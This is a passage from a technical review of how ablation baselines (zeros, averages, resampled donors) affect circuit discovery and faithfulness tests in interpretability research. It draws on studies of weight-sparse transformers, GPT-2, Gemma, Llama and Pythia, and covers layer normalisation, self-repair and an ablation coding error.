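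Some methods choose components without using the ablated model's loss. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* estimates each neuron's effect from gradients, keeps the highest-ranked neurons, and mean-ablates the rest only when scoring the result. This leaves less opportunity to select replacements that happen to help.

### Pruning with averages over pretraining data

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use mean ablation to search for circuits. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, and each of the 20 test tasks is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. The circuits' nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is one neuron, one coordinate of a head's internal vectors, or one coordinate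 that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

The search learns a number $\tau_i$ for each node, which decides whether the node keeps its activation or gets its average $\mu_i$ over the pretraining data:

$$\tilde a_i = m_i\,a_i(x) + (1-m_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The choice is the same for every prompt and every position. Since $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1, its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it, so Gao and colleagues use the slope of a smooth curve instead. They minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes, then look for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Finally, they fit a scale and a shift to the pruned model's logits because its probabilities are often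 badly calibrated, though they say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

At the same loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models (ordinary models without the limit on nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. The learned search also found much smaller circuits than a gradient-based ranking did. This may be because the learned search is better at finding the real mechanism, or because it makes more use of convenient replacements.

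The averages come from a wide range of Python code, so they preserve the constants that later layers need but carry little information about any one task. Paired donors would make the search criterion easier to meet, because the size penalty would favor deleting any node that handles what the two prompts share, such as a variable name.

### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues compare their test with causal scrubbing, which they divide into two conditions. First, if two values of a node are equivalent under an explanation, swapping them should not affect performance. Second, any node that is irrelevant under the explanation should be able to take any value it has on the pretraining data.

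They concede that their circuits do not fully meet either condition. To study the first, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. They describe mean ablation as a strictly weaker version of the second condition. This matches their early experiments but is not true of every network, since resampling passes and the mean fails in Example 2.

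Their defence answers the three objections that Chan and colleagues raised against averages:

- Off-distribution states matter only if the circuit depends on the nodes it leaves out, and such states should harm performance much more often than they help.
- Unpredictable effects on the score add noise and probably make circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.
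- If the model relies on variation that an average removes, the circuit may omit something important. To reduce this risk, they also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance.

The first two answers are more convincing for a circuit chosen in advance than for one found by search. An unusual state may harm performance in nearly every case, but a search selects for the exceptions. The third check shows that the circuit's nodes matter to the intact model, though they could serve a different function there than in the pruned model.

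Better evidence for a circuit comes from testing its predictions about the intact model on unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation to find a circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If the intact model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the intact model made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. But this was one of only three tasks whose circuits they interpreted by hand, and they picked those tasks because the circuits looked simple. They still think that full confidence in their circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing.

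### A replication with zeros

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
| Simplified IOI | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "her" |
| Question marks | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

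The main result mostly held up. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks, and two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits on the last task. Replacing the deleted nodes with zeros usually gave much smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. The pronoun matching circuit had about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages. Drori used zeros for the rest of the project.

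These circuits also looked interpretable, so Drori checked whether they described what the original model does. One check used a nonsense task where the model must continue with "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the required word over 95% probability. This circuit needed more nodes than the one for the real pronoun task, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour that the intact model would not be expected to have. Drori also points to earlier work in which similar searches of networks with random weights found subnetworks that did well on vision tasks.

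Drori also compared attention patterns. One head in the original model attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. In the pruned pronoun circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the parts of the head it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Individual nodes also changed roles. In the pruned IOI model, one node is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it lowers the score for "him". In the original model, the same node's activation at the end of the prompt does not depend on the first name. A node that detects questions in another pruned circuit does not detect them in the original model.

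For the last check, Drori searched for IOI circuits using only prompts in which the two people have different genders. Two rules then give the right pronoun:

- Use the gender of the first person.
- Use the opposite of the second person's gender.

Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The intact model scored 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second rule.

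### What the failures say about averages

All four checks used circuits found with zero ablation, so they do not show how often a search with mean ablation would fail in the same ways. We can still ask whether mean ablation would rule out these failures.

They would not rule out the uniform attention. The weight that a head gives to position $j$ out of $n$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{\,q\cdot k_l}}$$

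where $q$ is a vector from the current position and $k_j$ is a vector from position $j$ (a constant scaling factor is left out). If the search deletes every part of the $k$ vectors, they all become the same vector, and every weight is $1/n$. This happens whether the replacement is zero or an average, as long as it is the same at every position.

Using averages as the baseline would not remove the ambiguity in the IOI prompts either. Both rules give the right answer on every prompt used in the search, so the size penalty favours whichever rule needs fewer nodes. The baseline can affect which one does, but only same-gender prompts can show that the second rule is wrong.

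The nonsense task exposes a problem with the loss as well as the baseline. The loss rewards correct answers to the task, whether or not the intact model gives them. A search that minimised KL divergence from the intact model would not favour circuits that produce the nonsense answers. It could still select the wrong IOI rule, because that rule usually agrees with the intact model on opposite-gender prompts.

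Drori later wrote that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the four checks compared the two baselines. A larger circuit can include more of the real mechanism, but also more nodes that only correct for the replacements.

Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated, and found that the circuits missed many of the top 20. The missing nodes were often active on nearly all text, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep the model's activations in a normal range, much as a constant would. But the pattern appeared with both zero and mean ablation. Replacing a true constant with its mean changes nothing, so at least some of these nodes must do more than supply a constant.

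These results also make circuit size a poor reason to prefer a baseline. Li and Janson cite smaller circuits with lower loss as an advantage of optimal ablation, but Drori's smaller circuits were the ones that failed the checks.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, before computing their logits. Drori suggests that this helps pruned circuits succeed with very few nodes. Zeroing most nodes makes the stream much smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains.

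Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10, and everything else in the stream has size 30 at right angles to that direction. The overall size is $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} \approx 31.6$. If the search keeps only two of the nodes, which add 1 in total, and unrelated activity of size 1, the overall size is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.

| Model | Signal before rescaling | Divided by | Signal after rescaling |
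|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 31.6 | 0.32 |
| Pruned | 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Pruned, with the intact model's divisor | 1 | 31.6 | 0.03 |

The pruned model has a tenth of the original signal, but its final signal is more than twice as strong. The same effect could compensate for the head with uniform attention, which passes on only $1/n$ of the signal from the name.

This should happen less with averages, because the deleted nodes still write their average outputs and the stream stays larger. That may be one reason circuits found with averages needed more nodes.

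To test the explanation, Drori saved the divisors from the intact model's run on each batch of prompts and used them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts. With the saved divisors, circuits from the larger of two models were more faithful on same-gender prompts, but circuits from the smaller model were less faithful. Drori had tuned the search once for each model and task and reused those settings for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference. Drori thinks researchers should save the divisors anyway, but this does not fully solve the problem.

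### Errors that cancel

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition (splitting a model's weights into simpler parts) gave another explanation in a reply to Drori's post. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can delete several that matter to the computation if the resulting errors cancel out. The researcher said this can happen whether the deleted nodes are replaced with zeros or averages.

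Suppose that in the nonsense task, three nodes contribute to the logit of "when" minus the logit of "is". This difference should be positive for female names and negative for male names, and the two types of name are equally common.

| Node | Female name | Male name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| C | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intact model gives the two words equal logits. In the next table, the circuit is A alone. The table gives the logit difference for female and male names, followed by the average loss, when different nodes outside the circuit are ablated.

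| Ablated | Zeros | Loss | Averages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| B | −3, −1 | 1.68 | −1, +1 | 1.31 |
| C | +4, 0 | 0.36 | +2, −2 | 0.13 |
| B and C | +1, −1 | 0.31 | +1, −1 | 0.31 |

The usual test uses only the last row, where the circuit answers correctly under both baselines. But B and C do matter. Replacing B alone with its average makes the model prefer the wrong word on every prompt. The circuit in the last row answers correctly only because the search removed both nodes together.

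The proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. In this example, the average loss over the four rows is 0.76 with zeros and 0.61 with averages. Both are close to 0.69, the loss of an even guess. An adversary would ablate only B, which raises the loss to 1.68 with zeros and 1.31 with averages. A search that required a low loss in all four rows would therefore reject this circuit.

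The test with no ablation is also useful, because it shows that the intact model cannot do the task. Since some or most of the model often stays active, the circuit cannot rely on an unusually small residual stream. This fits the reply's claim that the method makes it unnecessary to save the layer normalisation divisors.

An unrestricted adversary can also break a faithful circuit by finding a combination of nodes whose ablation happens to disrupt one prompt. The reply recommends making the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. Researchers in parameter decomposition moved to random subsets and then to adversarial ones, but the reply gives no results for Drori's tasks. Unlike drawing a new donor, this remedy changes which nodes the researcher ablates, so it works with any baseline.

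### Why zeros can require larger circuits

Earlier studies of dense models found the opposite relation between baseline and size. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, pruned GPT-2 small on the acronym, IOI and Greater-Than tasks. They started at the last layer and considered one attention head or MLP block at a time, removing it if the KL divergence from the intact model rose by less than a threshold. At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation.

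On acronyms, using zeros as the baseline, they could remove about 20% of the model's parameters before accuracy quickly fell to zero. (The parameter percentages exclude the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back.) Using averages, they could remove 33% and keep 100% accuracy, leaving all the MLP blocks but only two attention heads. Removing 66% left three heads and six MLP blocks, with an accuracy of 83.6%.

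They suggest that zeros are more likely to push later components off-distribution. Zeros also remove support that the main circuit needs, such as information about position. In the acronym task, heads outside the published circuit supply some of this positional information. Averages over prompts with the same layout preserve it, so a search that uses them can leave those heads out.

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that their circuits tended to score higher under mean ablation than under zero ablation on Greater-Than and Docstring, and about the same on IOI. This supports the same pattern only indirectly, because it compares scores. Their method, CD-T, also starts from the difference between a head's activation and its average, which is the part that mean ablation removes. It then ranks heads by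 how much that difference contributes to the output or to later heads already in the circuit.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the order reversed:

| | García-Carrasco and colleagues | Drori |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Small weight-sparse models |
| Parts | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons and coordinates |
| Source of averages | Task prompts | Pretraining text |
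| Search | One part at a time | All parts together |
| Loss | KL divergence from the intact model | Loss on the task's answers |
| Smaller circuits with | Averages | Zeros, usually |

The sparsity of the activations probably matters. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models keep only about a quarter of node activations nonzero, and Drori's models have a similar restriction, so zero is a normal value for a node. Suppose a node has the value 8 on a quarter of all text and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 2. If the node stays at 0 throughout a narrow task, replacing it with zero changes nothing, but replacing it with its average adds 2 on every prompt. Thousands of such additions could disturb the model, and the search might have to keep extra nodes to compensate. A head in GPT-2 small usually has a nonzero output on every prompt, so zero is a much less natural value for it.

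The source of the averages matters for the same reason. The silent node's average over the task's own prompts would be 0, so the two baselines would be identical.

The search procedure could also contribute. García-Carrasco and colleagues accept each removal only if it does little additional harm at that point, so their search would miss two removals whose effects cancel if the first did too much damage alone. A search that adjusts all nodes together can find such pairs, and it has far more nodes to combine.

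These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to distinguish between them. In another reply to Drori, a commenter reports that ablating to zero generally gave larger circuits than ablating to the mean in their own experiments, but doesn't describe the set-up. Which baseline gives larger circuits may therefore depend on details that a general rule about sparse and dense models would leave out.

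García-Carrasco and colleagues also found that zero ablation seemed to work unexpectedly well on Greater-Than. Accuracy jumped to 100% after about half the model had been removed, and again when nearly everything had been removed. At those points the pruned model probably always answered "99", which is correct for every start year in the task. Its KL divergence from the intact model would still be large, so accuracy alone is a poor check on a pruned model.

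### A comparison that changes more than the baseline

Seth and colleagues used their CircuitKIT library to run six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and give each circuit two scores:

| Method | Patching score | Zero-ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The first four methods search with pairs of prompts. IBCircuit and CD-T need only the original prompts, and they are the only two that score higher with zeros than with patching. Each search may do best under the kind of baseline it used, but the pattern could also come from a difference in what the two scores ablate. The patching score replaces individual *connections* outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt, while the zero-ablation score removes whole *components*. In the re-tests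 of published circuits, switching between connections and components had a large effect even with the same baseline.

Both scores also use the altered prompt to define zero:

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference. If the altered prompt reversed the answer and changed $m$ from 3 to −3, a circuit with no preference between the names would score $(0 + 3)/6 = 0.5$. Zeroing everything could give this score, while patching everything would give 0. To isolate the effect of the baseline, a researcher would have to insert zeros and donor activations at the same connections in separate runs, and compare each result with a model fully ablated using the same baseline.

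## Heads and features in larger models, where baselines sometimes agree

In May 2026, a researcher working alone on Google's Gemma 2 2B had half written up a one-head circuit before checking it with a second baseline. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, on the residual stream after layer 12. One feature became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find the head behind it, the researcher ran 2,000 artificial sequences of the form "A B ... A", ablated the layer's heads one at a time and recorded the change in the feature:

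| Ablated head | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature when its output is replaced with zeros, but replacing the output of any of these heads with its average does not reduce the feature. The researcher attributes the first result to the use of zeros, because a head never outputs exactly zero in training.

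The result with averages may tell us less than it seems to, though. The averages came from the same sequences, and every sequence contains a repetition. Suppose the feature's activation is a sum $h + r$, where $h$ comes from head 3 and $r$ from everything else. The average activation is then

$$\text{zeros: } \mathbb{E}[r], \qquad \text{averages: } \mathbb{E}[h] + \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Replacing a head's output with its average leaves the feature's average activation unchanged, however much the head contributes. If head 3 supplied 5.7 of an average activation of 10, replacing its output with zeros would cut the feature's average activation by 57%, while replacing it with its average would leave the feature's average at 10.

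This can't be the whole explanation, because ablating head 6 reduced another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both baselines. The researcher's code also inserts the same vector at every position. If the average includes positions before the repetition, they dilute the signal. Averages over the matched control sequences, which the researcher had already used to identify the feature, would be a better test. Resample ablation, which the researcher did not try, would have the same weakness if its donors also contained repetitions.

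The researcher leaves open whether many heads each contribute a little or backup heads compensate for the missing one. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with this experiment, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and the autoencoder reads the residual stream at the end of that layer, so no other head can respond to the ablation. Only the steps after attention, chiefly the layer's MLP block, could compensate.

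The case covers one layer of one model, on artificial text. The contrast between baselines held when the researcher retrained the autoencoder from two other starting points, but the percentages come from a single run.

### Five heads in Llama 3.1 8B

The two baselines agreed closely in a check on a larger model. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. They zeroed random subsets of its 1,024 heads, measured accuracy each time, and estimated each head's contribution by regression. They then removed the five heads with the largest estimated effect on GSM8K. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

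| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Averages | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |

The gap of 4.3 points on GSM8K is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, whose standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9 points. Most of the drop, about 35 points, came from ablating two heads. Earlier work on arithmetic in this model found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The output of such heads has to change from problem to problem, and both baselines remove that variation. If the outputs also had a large constant part, replacing them with zeros would have done much more damage than replacing them with averages.

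Bair and colleagues call this a small set of results, and it leaves out the heads for which the baselines are most likely to give different results. They also found *universal heads*, whose removal damages many unrelated tasks, and excluded them from the search for mathematics heads. One of these, in the first layer, attends almost entirely to the marker that opens every text. The marker's vector is always the same at that point in the model, so the head should output nearly the same thing on every prompt. Zeroing the head lowered accuracy on programming tasks by 47 points. Mean ablation should do far less harm, but nobody has reported that comparison.

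### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani provide a broader check by repeating their main zero-ablation experiments with averages instead of zeros. They computed the averages separately at each position over altered prompts from the tested task. They found their circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), a similar ranking method that changes how gradients pass back through the model.

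They report two measures. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when a random set of the same size is removed, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The *specificity gap* is how many more points a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when other tasks' circuits are removed.

| Circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Gap, zeros | Gap, averages |
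|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The paper reaches the same conclusions under both baselines. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are. Across 180 combinations of model, task and removed circuit, the accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

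Individual results changed more than these averages suggest. The necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version. The specificity gap for EAP-IG's neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. On addition, the gap was larger with average baselines in three of the five models.

Some of the agreement was also to be expected. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models contain most of the 26 MLP blocks, and removing those should ruin a model whatever replaces them. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so two baselines that both destroy a behaviour will agree even if one is far more disruptive. Subtracting the loss from a random set is a more useful way to bring baselines into agreement, because it removes some of the general damage each baseline does.

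### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

All the checks above remove the components of interest and leave the rest of the model alone. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, also ran the reverse test. They searched two Llama 3.2 models for heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and tested them on Indonesian and four related languages with much less training data. The keep-only score is the share of the full model's accuracy that survives when all other heads are ablated. The removal score is the share lost when the chosen heads are ablated. These are averages over the five languages, in per cent:

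| Heads | Keep only, averages | Keep only, zeros | Remove, averages | Remove, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, circuit | 89.1 | 56.7 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| 1B model, random heads | 62.0 | 54.6 | 13.9 | 19.3 |
| 3B model, circuit | 90.9 | 64.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| 3B model, irrelevant heads | 62.1 | 69.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The "irrelevant heads" are a control set that the search had scored close to zero. On the keep-only test, the 3B circuit scores well above them with averages but below them with zeros. On the removal test, the circuit stays ahead under both baselines, although its score in the 3B model drops by almost half.

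Keeping only the circuit means replacing about 450 of the 1B model's 512 heads, while removing it means replacing about 63. The baseline therefore has many more chances to affect the result in the keep-only test. Mean ablation also had an advantage because Nur'aini and colleagues had trimmed their circuits to do well on both tests under that baseline.

The keep-only scores are also hard to interpret because the model chooses between three labels, so a guess is right about a third of the time. If the full model were right 60% of the time, guessing alone would score about 56% on this scale. Under zero ablation, the circuit and the controls may therefore both score close to guessing, and if so, their order means little. Nur'aini and colleagues treat removal as the more informative test under zero ablation, which seems right, but the claim that the circuit is *sufficient* then depends on mean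 ablation.

### Eight replacement rules for the same heads

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tried a wider range of baselines on fixed sets of heads in Pythia-410M. Each prompt contains 200 letters, each B or C, followed by a choice between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how the logit difference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for up to 12 heads responsible for the change.

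They scored each set of heads in two ways. *Shrink* is the share of the effect that disappears when they ablate the heads. *Match* is how closely the effect returns when they replace the heads' activations with those from prompts with the other count. A perfect score on either is 1.

The audit combined different rules for the two steps. For ablation, the researchers used zeros, averages or resampled donors. For the second step, they used:

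- averages
- a matched prompt
- one random donor for all the heads
- a separate donor for each head
- random values with the same mean and covariance as real activations

The table gives the lowest score across the eight combinations they tried.

| Order of the letters | Lowest shrink | Lowest match |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
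| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

In the paper's main experiment, random sets of heads had an average shrink between 0.02 and 0.07, so the selected heads clearly matter under every rule. But under the least favourable rule, none of the four sets reaches the shrink of at least 0.85 that the researchers aimed for during the search, and two miss the target match of at least 0.70. Li and colleagues report only the minimum for each ordering, so we can't tell from the audit which baseline was harshest. The audit is also weighted towards zero ablation, which five of its eight combinations use.

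Shrink is less sensitive to constants than most scores because it compares two sets of prompts. If the heads add to the output and a researcher replaces them with a constant $c$, the remaining effect is

$$(c + r_{150}) - (c + r_{50}) = r_{150} - r_{50}$$

where $r$ is what the rest of the model contributes at each count. The constant cancels, so zeros and averages give the same answer. Any difference between them has to come from nonlinear steps.

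### What predicts agreement

In the additive examples, zero ablation costs more than mean ablation by the square of the constant part. With several components, what counts is the sum of their constants:

$$\text{extra loss from zeros} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\Big)^2$$

Suppose each component contributes a constant of size 0.1. If all the constants have the same sign, replacing 5 components adds 0.25 to the loss and replacing 450 adds 2,025. If the signs are random, the expected additions are 0.05 and 4.5. The added loss grows with the number of components in both cases, but much faster when the constants have the same sign.

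This fits the close agreement for five heads in Llama and the large differences when Nur'aini and colleagues replaced hundreds. It also fits the Gemma case, where one head was enough to cause a conflict, if the average output of that head is large.

Harm from an unnatural replacement value lowers accuracy whether a researcher ablates the circuit or its complement. Lower accuracy counts as evidence for the circuit when the circuit is removed, but against it when only the circuit is kept. A harsh baseline can therefore make the same heads look more necessary and less sufficient. A random control set corrects for some of this, but not if the chosen heads have larger constants than the random ones.

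These studies differ in model, task and score as well as in the number of components, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. A direct test would measure every head's average output in one model, then ablate larger and larger sets with both baselines.

### Components that compensate

When researchers ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads made up for most of the loss, whether the ablation used averages or zeros. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* reports it under resample ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Results varied so much between donors that the researchers averaged over 15 donors. The model had been trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require training with parts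 missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary text, mainly with resample ablation. They start from a head's *direct effect*, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later steps have repaired 0.3. Researchers found such repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

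Some of the repair needs no backup component at all. It comes from the final layer normalisation, the same effect that Drori proposed for pruned circuits, and removing a single head can be enough to cause it. If the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Take a correct token with a logit of 15 and a last-layer head with a direct effect of 0.5:

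| $S/S'$ | Change in the logit when the head is removed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | −0.21 |
| 1.05 | +0.23 |

A 2% change in the divisor hides more than half the head's effect, and a 5% change makes a helpful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda compared three baselines on one head of Pythia-160M that shows the pattern clearly. On the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 in 100% of cases with zeros, 98.75% with averages and 90.66% with resampling. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the logit of a token that the head had been supporting. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed. They roughly estimate that, across models, changes in the divisor offset around 30% of a head's direct effect.

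Active compensation could also depend on the baseline. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies the IOI task with the three name mover heads ablated. Two later heads that normally push down the predicted name account for 39% of the repair, because they push less once the name movers stop promoting it. Replacing the name movers' outputs with zeros leaves these later heads less to suppress. Replacing them with outputs from a donor that promote "Anna" gives the later heads a new name to suppress, so they could respond differently even though the same heads were ablated.

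Agreement between baselines is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. If later heads compensate under both zero and mean ablation, both tests will show a small effect. This may do only limited harm to circuit searches. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation seldom changes which ones a search keeps. It is more likely to change whether a search keeps a borderline component.

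### A coding error that can pass for a baseline effect

An ablation can also go wrong because the code replaces the wrong numbers. In GPT-2, an attention block places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. The block then adds the result to the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports that existing code meant to remove a head instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the block's output after the mixing, when the slice already combined outputs from every head.

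A block with two heads shows the difference. Let the heads output $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and let the projection produce $(h_1 + h_2,\; h_1 - h_2)$:

| Intervention | Output of the block |
|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) |
| Remove head 1 before the projection | (1, −1) |
| Zero the first slot after the projection | (0, 2) |

The last row still contains information from head 1 and has lost some from head 2.

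Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a task that has the model repeat a sequence of words. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. On the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The rank correlation between the two versions in GPT-2 small was 0.11. Li and Janson ranked the same model's components on IOI and found a rank correlation of 0.59 between zeros and paired donors. The tasks differ, but the error seems to change a ranking more than a change of baseline does.

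If a researcher uses faulty code for zero ablation and correct code for mean ablation, the results will conflict, and the researcher might naturally blame the baseline. A common sanity check is to replace a component's activation with itself and confirm that nothing changes. This check would miss the mistake, because restoring the wrong slice also changes nothing. Huang instead tests that the code changes only the chosen head's slice of the projection's *input*.

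The Gemma case needs the same check. The code printed with it applies mean ablation to the output of the whole attention block and then selects a head by number, which makes sense only if that output still keeps the heads separate. Until someone confirms where both interventions took place, the contrast between −57% and +7% could be partly due to a difference in code.
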